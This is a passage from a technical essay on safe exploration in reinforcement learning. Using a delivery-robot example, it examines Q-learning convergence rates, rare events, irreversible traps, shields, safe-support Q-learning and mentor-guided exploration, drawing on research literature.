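An entry that is still wrong when training stops can make other entries wrong too, depending on the direction of its error. In the earlier examples, an untried entry for "proceed" leaves the other entries correct if it stays below the entry for waiting, but raises them if it stays above.

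Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate bounds for overestimates and underestimates. Underestimates can be compared with what would happen under an optimal policy. Overestimates are harder to control because they can change which action is greedy, so their bound can shrink more slowly. This is a difference between two upper bounds and need not appear in every run, but Lee gives examples in which it does. The analysis assumes that training samples every state-action pair with positive probability, so it doesn't apply to the robot that never proceeds.

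### Step sizes and older results

Two step-size schedules can both satisfy the convergence theorem yet require very different training times. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, compare a step size of 1/t at time t with 1/tʷ, where w is between 1/2 and 1. Their bound on the training time grows polynomially with H for 1/tʷ but exponentially for 1/t, and they show with a simple example that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

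The delivery robot shows the same effect if nobody ever steps into the path. It then only has to learn that driving is worth 10. With a step size of 1/n at the nth drive, each drive removes only a fraction 0.1/n of the remaining error. An estimate that starts at zero reaches only 7.65 after a million drives, and it takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ drives to get within 1% of the true value. With a step size of 1/n^0.75, it takes about 23,000 drives.

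Rarely visited state-action pairs make the bound for the learning rate 1/t much worse. Li and colleagues restate this bound with a factor of the cover time raised to the power H, where the cover time is how long the agent takes to visit every pair at least once. For the robot with ε = 0.1, the cover time is about 20,000 and H is 10, so that factor alone is about 10⁴³.

Szepesvari's earlier paper, *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, gives a bound that also depends on how unevenly the agent visits the pairs. Let R be the ratio of the lowest visit frequency to the highest. When γ is above 1/2, the error after t steps is eventually at most a constant times 1/t^(R(1−γ)). For the delivery robot, R is about 1/20,000 and the exponent is about 1/200,000, so halving the bound takes 2^200,000 times as many steps.

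This number reflects the method of proof more than the robot's learning. The proof divides training into rounds, each ending once the agent has updated every pair at least once. It counts only one update per pair in each round, though the robot typically updates the entry for driving about 20,000 times. Szepesvari acknowledges that the bound isn't tight and suggests that a more complicated definition of R would improve it.

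The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, step sizes of 1/n for each state-action pair's nth visit, and pairs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Szepesvari extends it to agents whose behaviour settles down during learning, provided every pair keeps a positive long-run frequency. If the agent's behaviour becomes greedy in the limit, the frequency of suboptimal actions falls to zero and the theorem no longer applies. He expects similar rates in that case but doesn't prove them.

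### Exploration that fades

The bounds in the table have the same limitation because they assume a fixed behaviour policy. When exploration decays, as in the work of Singh and colleagues, μ_min shrinks towards zero and hitting times can grow without limit. A designer who phases out exploration to make training safer therefore also slows learning about the actions she wants the agent to avoid.

One exploration rule is softmax choice, in which the probability of each action is proportional to e^(Q/temperature). As the temperature falls, the choice shifts from nearly uniform to nearly greedy. The temperature at step n is about 1/(b log n), where b controls how fast it falls. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the error after n steps shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/2 − 3bHR_max), so a larger b means slower learning. The guarantee requires bHR_max to be below 1/6.

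Shifting the delivery robot's rewards up by 100 makes R_max 101, so the theorem requires the temperature to still be above about 439 after a million steps. At that temperature, even a robot with perfectly accurate estimates would proceed at about 44% of encounters, because the value of waiting is only 100 higher than the value of proceeding. If the temperature falls faster, the robot may still learn correctly, but this theorem no longer guarantees it.

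### Rare outcomes of common actions

A record of visits would show that the robot has rarely been in state P, but it can't reveal a rare outcome of an action that the robot takes often.

In the earlier speeding example, the robot earns 1.1 per step by speeding and 1 by driving normally. Suppose that speeding causes a collision once in 10,000 tries, with a penalty of 10,000. Collisions then reduce the reward for speeding by an average of 1 per step, ten times what speeding gains, so the designer's reward correctly makes normal driving the better choice. But the probability of 3,000 tries without a collision is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74. In about three runs out of four, a robot that has tried speeding 3,000 times has received only the higher reward, and if training stops there, its greedy policy is to speed.

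After 3,000 harmless tries at speeding, a designer can rule out only collision probabilities above about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. In this case, she would need about 46,000 tries for a 99% chance of seeing at least one collision. She could easily think the estimate had converged after 3,000 tries, because the visit count is high and, with a step size of 1/n, the estimate is hardly moving.

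Those tries can happen very quickly in deployment. If she installs the table in 1,000 robots and they all speed, they will have a collision every ten steps on average between them, even though there was probably no collision in training.

A rare state lowers μ_min in Peng's bound. A rare outcome with a large penalty leaves μ_min unchanged but widens the range of rewards, which the designer must rescale to lie between 0 and 1 for the bound to apply. Normal driving is worth 0.9 more than speeding, so the error in each estimated value must be below 0.45 to guarantee that the two are ranked correctly. Dividing by a reward range of about 10,000 reduces this tolerance to 0.000045, which makes 1/tolerance² about 500 million, compared with about 4 for the choice between waiting and proceeding.

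### Oversampling rare events in a simulator

With a simulator, the designer can make rare events happen more often. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, study events that occur with a small probability regardless of what the agent does, such as a failed link in a computer network or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Their simulator raises this probability, and the agent corrects for the change by multiplying each target by the true probability of what happened divided by its probability in the simulator.

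Suppose the simulator puts a person in the path after half of all drives instead of one in a thousand. A drive that leads to P gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and one that leads back to W gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The average weighted target for driving then equals the real-world average. The robot now spends a third of its steps in P, so the 90 encounters it needs take about 270 steps instead of 90,000.

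In this example, only updates for driving need the weights, because what happens after the robot waits or proceeds doesn't depend on how often people appear. Without the weights, Q(W,drive) would converge to about 6.90 instead of 9.991. The robot would still wait in P, but if it had a choice of streets, an error like this could lead it to avoid good ones.

Frank and colleagues' algorithm estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy, whereas Q-learning searches for the best policy. They prove that its estimates converge, both in a table and with a linear approximation. They also report that it compares well with ordinary learning on randomly generated MDPs and on a large network planning task. In their analysis, most of the noise in the estimates comes from rare events, because so little of the data concerns them. An event with a probability of one in a thousand, for example, accounts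 for only about a thousandth of the data. Oversampling such events reduces this noise while adding little to the noise from the rest of the data.

Their algorithm adjusts the simulated probability of the rare event during training, toward the share of a state's value that comes from that event. This may not give a designer the coverage she wants. For a robot that always proceeds, the target probability of meeting a person is about 0.9% per drive, nearly nine times the natural rate. For a robot that always waits, it is about 0.09%, slightly below the natural rate, because a person in the path hardly affects that robot's return. The lower rate suits evaluating a waiting policy, but it gives the robot no extra chances to learn what proceeding does. To provide those chances, the designer would have to set the probability herself or impose a minimum, which the algorithm allows.

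With this method, she doesn't need to know how the environment behaves during or between rare events, but the simulator has to reproduce that behavior. She does need to know which states count as rare events and their true probabilities. As Frank and colleagues formulate it, the method excludes events whose probability depends on the agent's action, such as collisions caused by speeding. The same kind of weighting could cover those events if she knew their true probability for each action.

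A mistake in that probability carries over into the result. If she believes that speeding causes a collision once in 100,000 tries when the real figure is once in 10,000, the estimated penalty from collisions falls from 1 per step to 0.1, which equals what the robot gains by speeding. Simulating more collisions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. If she left an event out of the simulator because she never thought of it, the robot can train there forever without encountering it.

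## Dangerous and irreversible states

Premise 4 of the alignment argument is that the visits required for training do no unacceptable harm. A simulated collision hurts nobody, so a designer can easily satisfy this premise if her simulator includes the danger. When the robot learns on a real street, the harm depends on how often it tries the dangerous action and whether it can continue afterwards.

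### Counting the collisions

In the original example, the delivery robot receives a penalty of 100 for a collision and then drives on. If it already ranks waiting highest in P, it proceeds only when it explores, so its overall probability of proceeding is ε/2. With a constant ε of 0.1, this gives about 50 collisions in 1,000 encounters.

A GLIE policy, whose exploration fades but never stops, does much less damage. With ε = 1/n at the nth encounter, the expected number of collisions in 1,000 encounters is:

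½ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 3.7

About 1.5 of these come in the first ten encounters. The total is 7.2 after a million encounters and grows without limit, but it takes about 10⁴³ encounters to reach 50.

The convergence theorem requires infinitely many tries. A defender can answer that no robot runs forever, and that Even-Dar and Mansour showed that a finite number of tries is enough if the designer accepts a small chance of failure. Premise 4 then becomes a judgement about how many harmful tries are acceptable. A designer may accept three or four scraped kerbs to get an accurate table. If the robot is hitting people, most designers would allow no tries, so the robot would never update "proceed" in P and premise 2 would fail.

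### When the first collision is the last

Now suppose a collision destroys the robot. "Proceed" still gives a reward of −100, but it leads to a new state B (broken), a trap where the reward is zero forever and no action leads out. Proceeding is now worth −100 and waiting is still worth 8.992, so the best policy hasn't changed.

To survive n encounters, the robot must avoid proceeding at every one of them. With ε = 1/n, the probability of this is:

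(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/6) … (1 − 1/(2n)) ≈ 1/√(πn)

This is 1.8% after 1,000 encounters, and it tends to zero. With ε = 1/n², exploration fades fast enough for some robots to survive forever:

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/18) … ≈ 0.36

| Exploration rate at the nth encounter | Expected collisions in 1,000 encounters, if the robot can drive on | Chance of surviving 1,000 encounters, if it can't | Chance of surviving forever |
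|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0 |
| 1/n | 3.7 | 1.8% | 0 |
| 1/n² | 0.8 | 36% | 36% |

The robots that survive under the last schedule are exactly those that have never tried proceeding. Their Q-table entry for proceeding is still the initial value, so the convergence theorem no longer applies to them.

No other schedule avoids this. Let pₙ be the probability that the robot takes the fatal action at the nth encounter, given that it is still running. The probability that it survives forever is the product of all the factors 1 − pₙ. Each factor is at most e^(−pₙ), so the product is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)). If the probabilities have an infinite sum, the robot is certain to end up broken. If the sum is finite and no pₙ equals 1, the robot has some chance of surviving forever, but it would try the action only finitely many times even if someone repaired it after every collision.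 This follows from the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, which implies that the tries go on forever exactly when their probabilities have an infinite sum. Singh and colleagues used the same lemma to prove that GLIE policies try everything infinitely often.

A designer could try to make the robot almost certain to outlast its useful life by having it explore very rarely. With ε = 0.01/n, the sum is still infinite, but the chance of breaking is only 3.7% in the first 1,000 encounters and 6.9% in the first million. These are also the chances that the robot has learned anything about proceeding, because only broken robots have any evidence. A broken robot may have the right ranking in its table, but it will never be in P again to use it.

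If the fatal outcome is random, the robots that survive collect misleading evidence. Suppose that when the robot proceeds, people jump aside 95% of the time, and it earns 1 and drives on. The other 5% of the time, it breaks. Waiting is much better, with a value of 8.99 against about 4.5 for proceeding. But a surviving robot has seen only harmless passes, so once it has tried proceeding often enough, the value in its table is about 1 point higher for proceeding than for waiting. It then proceeds at every encounter and lasts about 20 more encounters. More experience would correct the estimate only if the robot could break many times.

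The trap also stops the robot from learning about other states. With ε = 1/n, half of all robots break at their first encounter, after about a thousand steps, and their entries outside B never change after that.

### Resets and communicating environments

Most of the theory avoids the dilemma by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone lets the agent out of them. Singh and colleagues assume a communicating environment because learning effectively usually requires visiting each state many times. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call such environments ergodic and observe that researchers tend to present the assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practical problems. For example, a crashed helicopter can't take off again by itself.

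The other common assumption is that training consists of episodes, after each of which the agent returns to a starting state. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) describes a tabular Q-learner trained this way. An episode ends as soon as the agent enters a catastrophic state, and the next begins from a random starting state. The agent explores with a constant ε of 0.5 for 500,000 episodes, so it can enter catastrophic states hundreds of thousands of times and learn from them. In the two settings tested, its learned state values have correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 with the exact solution.

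For the delivery robot, a reset means buying a new robot. With ε = 0.1, 1,000 encounters would destroy about 50 robots, the same as the number of collisions in the reversible version. Learning continues after each replacement. It also continues in a fleet that shares one table, because one robot's collision updates the values the others use. Neither approach undoes the harm to the people the robots have hit.

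Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested training without resets on simulated tasks in which a single setting controls how easily the agent can get into a state it can't leave. In one task, a robot arm moves an object around a table, and harder settings put the targets closer to the edge. After 10 million steps of training without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% at the easiest setting to 95% at the hardest. Agents trained with resets never put the object out of reach in test runs.

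To check that the edge hadn't simply made the task harder, Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf that catches falling objects within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often, but no run ended in a trap. The arm used a neural network and an algorithm other than Q-learning, but the explanation is the same product of survival probabilities as for the delivery robot. They also bound the risk within a single episode for agents with resets. Over many episodes, such an agent can still knock the object off many times, and someone has to retrieve it each time.

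Methods designed for learning without resets did no better in a related task, where the agent has to steer past a force too strong to escape. One of them came from *Learning to Undo* (2025), which reports that rolling back damaging steps cut falls by more than 99.8% in CliffWalking, a standard test problem. In the usual version, an agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start, so every fall is reversible. In the force task, an agent that planned with a learned model of the environment found a safe route, but it had been caught by the force while exploring.

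Some definitions of success assume recoverability less explicitly. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) notes that without resets, a useful bound on average-reward regret needs an assumption such as a communicating environment. An alternative, γ-regret, needs no such assumption because it compares the agent with the best behaviour from the states the agent has reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) objects that under this measure, an agent that ruins everything on its first step can still count as a success if it does as well as possible from then on.

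### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

The dilemma extends beyond Q-learning and random exploration. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a version of it for any agent guaranteed to act optimally in the long run, however it explores.

They consider all computable environments, meaning all those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These include worlds that never return to the same state and worlds whose rules change over time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that the maximum reward forever has a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best possible value and the value of its own policy tends to zero with probability 1:

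V*(history so far) − V(history so far) → 0

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the optimal value and the value of its own policy tends to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero. For example, suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. Strong optimality requires the agent's probability of choosing the better action to tend to 1. Weak optimality requires only that the share of steps on which it chooses that action tends to 1, so the agent can keep exploring in bursts as long as they become rare enough.

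Both values in this formula are measured from the agent's present situation, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal. Every policy earns the broken delivery robot the same reward, so the gap is zero. The definition doesn't account for how much better off the robot would be if it had never proceeded. It is therefore a weak requirement, but Cohen and colleagues stress that even this is dangerous.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible.

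An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. More exactly, some recognisable kind of situation must recur forever, and some plan of fixed length, started in that situation, must cause the event with at least a fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses all such opportunities. A weakly optimal agent may keep getting these opportunities, but they can't keep taking up a fixed share of its time.

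The main step in the proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent keeps returning to the same kind of situation but carries out some plan there only seven times. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent carries out the plan for the eighth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable too, and nothing the agent has observed can rule it out. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both environments, and in the second it passes up the maximum reward every time the situation recurs. By the No Heaven assumption, what it gets instead stays clearly below 1, so its gap from the optimum doesn't tend to zero and it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of tries.

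The rest of the argument repeats the survival calculation. If the plan destroys the agent with probability at least 5% each time, the chance of surviving N separate tries is at most 0.95^N, which approaches zero because N can grow without limit.

This theorem doesn't directly cover Q-learners, because they aren't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the exploration rate shrinks like 1/t, the agent can miss features of the world that appear more and more rarely. But the conflict remains even if the agent only has to handle every finite MDP. When ε = 1/n², 36% of the robots never proceed, so they would never find out if proceeding led to a street with huge rewards instead of a breakdown. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward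 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which.

### Objections to the theorem

Requiring an agent to cope with every computable environment may seem unreasonable. In the online discussion *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one commenter said that he knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so he can do well without exploring exhaustively. Cohen agreed that one could simply follow the optimal policy for the true environment, but replied that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, one still has to give up some knowledge or risk destruction.

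I think the commenter's objection succeeds against the theorem but weakens the alignment argument. An agent that can rule out a fatal action leading to paradise has no reason to try it. But somebody has to give the agent that knowledge, and Q-learning was attractive because the agent could start without any. If the designer already knows that driving at people is never worthwhile, she can remove the action from P, and the robot's good behaviour there no longer depends on what it has learned.

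The word "incapacitated" is also open to objection, because losing the opportunity to be destroyed can be good. If an engineer fits a brake that the robot's software can't override, hitting people becomes inaccessible and the theorem holds without anyone getting hurt. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a huge amount of ability before it couldn't destroy itself, since even a pen gives a person the means to do serious harm. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two outcomes occurs, or when, so a fatal action may come long after the agent has stopped being useful.

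Wei Dai asked in the same discussion why the conclusion wasn't to replace asymptotic optimality with Bayesian optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a probability for each possible environment and maximises expected reward, so it can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second has a prior probability of one half of giving 0 forever, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 ever after. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

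The theorem does not apply to this agent because the agent might stay wrong forever. Cohen replied to Dai that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore strike a sensible balance between learning and safety, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, argued that some exploration is still safe. A person who tries a new dish doesn't know whether they will like it, but is confident that it won't kill them. An agent with a good model of the world could explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing will go permanently wrong.

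### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel had already turned a similar idea into an algorithm. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it as it learns. It may explore only if it could return home with at least a chosen probability δ whenever someone calls it back. With δ = 0.98, for example, a helicopter must be able to land safely in at least 98% of cases.

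Their definition applies to whole policies because labeling individual states or actions as safe isn't enough. An action with a small risk may be acceptable once but almost certainly fatal if the agent keeps repeating it. The definition also requires a single return policy that works with high enough probability across all the possible worlds. A way back may exist in every world, but if it is on the left in one and on the right in another, an agent that can't tell them apart may go the wrong way.

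Averaging the possible worlds into one model can also go wrong. Suppose a door on the way back is either always locked or never locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push opens it half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing is sure to get home. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Any policy that meets this condition is safe at the chosen level, given the agent's beliefs, but some safe policies fail it.

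They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could go down steep slopes but couldn't climb back up, so every crater was a potential trap. They measured how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
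| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the other three, the more cautious rovers learned less. Where traps are common, though, an agent needs some caution to explore well. A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet on this terrain.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reports a similar result on a smaller patch of Mars. A rover that avoided unsafe ground but didn't check for a way back quickly reached a place from which it couldn't safely continue. When it checked for both, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to environments where actions have random results, and requires a route back that still works if a random result takes the agent off it once.

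These rovers can judge a slope before driving down it by measuring the ground from a distance or inferring it from nearby ground. Moldovan and Abbeel regard this ability to learn about state-action pairs before visiting them as critical for safety. A tabular Q-learner lacks it, so the delivery robot can't know beforehand that proceeding leads to B.

The agent's ability to return to an earlier state also doesn't guarantee that other people are safe. In the original version of the example, the robot hits someone and returns to W, so a return-preserving rule would allow the collision. The designer could make the collision irreversible by adding a permanent record of injuries to the state. But a permanent record of completed deliveries would make deliveries irreversible too, and a rule against every irreversible change would then stop the robot from doing its job. The designer therefore has to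 decide which changes matter.

### Declining to act

Another way to learn when harm may be irreversible is to let the agent do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that sees a new input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent knows that committing is beneficial for a familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance from that input. The model has no traps and uses the unlimited loss in their place.

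Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent needs caution. Suppose the reward for committing falls steadily with distance, and inputs are occasionally so unfamiliar that the average distance is infinite. Then an agent that commits in the first round regardless of the input has an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms make this mistake because they begin by trying every action once.

They also prove that caution has limits. Suppose that all T inputs lie at distance T from the familiar one, and that committing there gives a reward of either 1 or 1 − LT. Abstaining doesn't show the agent which reward committing would give. If the agent never commits, it may miss a total reward of T, and if it commits even once, it may lose about LT. Either way, its average loss per round compared with the best choice doesn't shrink to zero as T grows.

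Between these extremes, learning is possible. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops wherever committing has proved harmful. If the inputs come from one fixed distribution, its average loss per round tends to zero. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions that describe an input, so it is most useful when there are few. The bound also depends on having a safe way to do nothing. The delivery robot has one, since it can always wait, but a car in fast traffic may not.

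## Learning about danger without entering it

The delivery robot would have to hurt somebody to learn by trial that driving at people hurts them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) notes that an agent needs outside knowledge to explore without ever visiting an undesirable state. This knowledge can come from a designer's rules, a mentor's example, a deliberately low guess about the value of untried actions, or records of earlier accidents.

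### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions but leaves it free to choose among the rest as it learns. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction. The specification is a set of rules about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows". The abstraction is a coarse model of what the environment might do after each action, and it does not need to include probabilities.

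The algorithm treats the task as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. It first marks the states that break a rule as dangerous. It then adds any state from which the environment can force the agent into a dangerous one, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until none are left to add. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent out of the marked states. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that this calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model and that current methods handle billions of states.

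In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. After each switch, the valve has to keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring a tank at 94 litres to its limit before the valve can close again. The shield can act this early because the model includes the delay.

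Shields also preserve convergence. Removing the blocked actions leaves a smaller MDP, and Q-learning converges to its optimal values if the usual conditions hold there. The agent may need to observe the shield's internal state, such as the time since the last switch, and any rule for replacing blocked actions must stay fixed. For the delivery robot, a shield that blocks "proceed" in P leaves only driving in W and waiting in P. Training can cover both without a collision, and their values converge to the correct 9.991 and 8.992.

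Alshiekh and colleagues tested tabular Q-learning on two grids where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order. On one grid, the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and on the other it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. On the grid with the opponent, the shielded robot learned a shorter path when it ranked three actions, the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one, and corrections carried no penalty. It settled on a longer path when corrections were penalised or when it proposed only one action.

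Banning all risk is often impractical. A drone, for example, can't rule out every gust of wind. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the agent could still keep the probability of harm below a threshold over a fixed number of steps. They tested shields that covered the next 20 steps on a drone delivering packages between buildings, in wind that pushed it off course 5% of the time. Drones with a threshold of 3% or 5% learned faster and collected more reward than an unshielded drone or one with a threshold of zero, which took a long detour around the buildings. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions.

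However, the threshold doesn't limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, each with a choice between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The threshold is 10% over the four steps. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps has a 34% chance of disaster.

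All these guarantees depend on the model being correct. A shield can prevent the robot from entering a state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that the camera recognises a person. If the environment does something the model rules out, the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield then need not block any action. They argue that some model is unavoidable, since without one nobody could tell which actions are unsafe. But it can be much simpler than a model of the whole task. The water tank's shield, for example, doesn't need to include how energy use depends on the water level, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

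### Taking the shield off

After training, a designer might be tempted to remove the shield, because the robot has waited for every pedestrian. But the robot may have waited only because the shield gave it no choice. The effect of removing it depends on how training treated the blocked action. In each row below, the entry for waiting has converged to 8.992, and the updates take the maximum over permitted actions only:

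| Treatment of "proceed" in P during training | Final entry for "proceed" | Greedy choice without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Never offered, initial value 0 | 0 | wait |
| Never offered, initial value 10 | 10 | proceed |
| Replaced by waiting, attempt scored as −1 | 7.992 | wait |
| Replaced by waiting, attempt credited with the actual reward | 8.992 | tie |

In the first two rows, the entry is still the designer's initial guess, as it was with the careful driver's records. In the last row, the robot has learned that proposing to proceed works exactly as well as proposing to wait. This is true while the shield is on, because the robot waits either way.

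Scoring the attempt as −1 gives the right ranking here if the robot proposes to proceed often enough during training, but the penalty must be large enough. If waiting scored −2, an attempt scored as −1 would rank above it. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that penalties don't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, and they keep the shield on after training with either scoring method. Removing the shield violates premise 5 of the alignment argument, since the agent no longer acts in the environment it trained in.

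### Restrictions that depend on the route

If a shield always blocks an action in a given state, the agent cannot learn about that state-action pair. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, studies restrictions that avoid this problem because they depend on how the agent reached the state.

Suppose a faulty motor makes it risky for a robot on a grid to move right twice in a row. A supervisor program blocks "right" in a state if the robot has just moved right, but allows it if the robot arrived from above or below. The robot can therefore try every action in every state on some visit. A stricter rule might allow "right" only after two consecutive moves up. On Chen's 4×4 grid, the robot then can't move right from any state in the lower two rows, so the Q-table entries for those moves never change.

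The supervisor's rule preserves coverage if, for every state-action pair, at least one permitted route leads to the state and the action is allowed after that route. The supervisor can enforce the rule without knowing anything about the environment. To check in advance whether the rule preserves coverage, Chen assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the designer knows how it works.

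This approach suits harm that comes from a sequence of actions. It doesn't help with "proceed" in P, which is dangerous however the robot got there. The restriction also prevents harm only during training. Chen aims to learn the optimal policy for the unrestricted task, and that policy may well include moving right twice in a row.

### Safe-support Q-learning

Instead of a list of forbidden actions, a designer may have a policy that she trusts to stay safe. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, train an agent entirely on the experience of such a policy. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to be random enough to explore the safe region. They change the Q-learning target so that actions the safe policy rarely takes have less influence:

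r + γλ ln Σ b(a′|s′) e^(Q(s′,a′)/λ)

Here b(a′|s′) is the probability that the safe policy takes action a′ in the next state s′, mixed with a small uniform probability so that it is never zero. The agent uses this mixture only to calculate the target, not to choose actions. The number λ sets how strongly the safe policy influences the target. When λ is very large, the target uses the average value of the next actions under the safe policy. When λ is very small, the target is close to the ordinary maximum.

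The formula comes from choosing the action probabilities that maximize the expected Q-value minus λ times their Kullback–Leibler divergence from b. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The resulting policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to b(a|s) e^(Q(s,a)/λ). Lim and colleagues prove that exactly one table satisfies the corresponding Bellman equation, using the same shrinking argument as for ordinary Q-learning.

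In the delivery robot example, the new target makes a bad initial value less harmful but doesn't remove the dependence on that value. Suppose the safe policy always waits, the mixing gives proceeding a probability of 1%, and the untried entry for proceeding starts at 10. With λ = 1, the learned policy proceeds at about 2.7% of encounters, compared with 100% for ordinary Q-learning. With λ = 0.1, it proceeds at more than 99%. If the entry starts at 0 and λ is 1, the policy proceeds about once in 800,000 encounters.

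Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and must avoid holes in the ice. Their safe policy never took actions that led to holes. Both ordinary Q-learning and the new method learned better policies than the one that supplied the experience. The new method learned faster, varied less across five training runs, and assigned lower values near the holes.

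In both tables, the values of unvisited unsafe pairs were still zero after training. In FrozenLake, zero happens to be the correct value, because falling into a hole brings neither reward nor penalty. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if the initial values were too high. For example, a penalty for each step could make an ordinary greedy agent prefer the unvisited pairs because their values are still zero, as it did with the delivery robot.

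The second test was CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, earning a reward of 1 per step. Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe and based the safe policy on a conventional feedback controller. They used neural networks here instead of tables. When the agent could only push left or right, their method reached the maximum score, while most of the alternatives failed or were unstable. It also kept the pole closer to vertical across most score levels.

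The method did much worse when the agent could vary the force continuously and had to estimate the safe policy from recorded data. Its scores were low, and its values no longer matched the returns it achieved. An estimated policy can also give probability to actions that never appear in the safe records, so Lim and colleagues don't let it act during training. The method assumes that the behaviour policy stays within the safe set. They describe this assumption as mainly conceptual, since it may be easy to ensure in some environments and hard in others.

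### Letting a mentor explore

Under a theorem by Cohen and colleagues, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They also propose an agent called Mentee that explores more safely. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, who chooses the action. Otherwise, it takes the action that would earn the most reward according to its current beliefs.

Mentee starts with a probability for every computable environment and for each policy the mentor might be following. It updates these as it gains experience, and it is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its probability of deferring is:

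Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) × min{1, (c/m) × gain(m,k)}

The sum runs over every possible number of mentored steps m and every k from 0 to m − 1. The quantity gain(m,k) is how much information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and c is a constant. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability.

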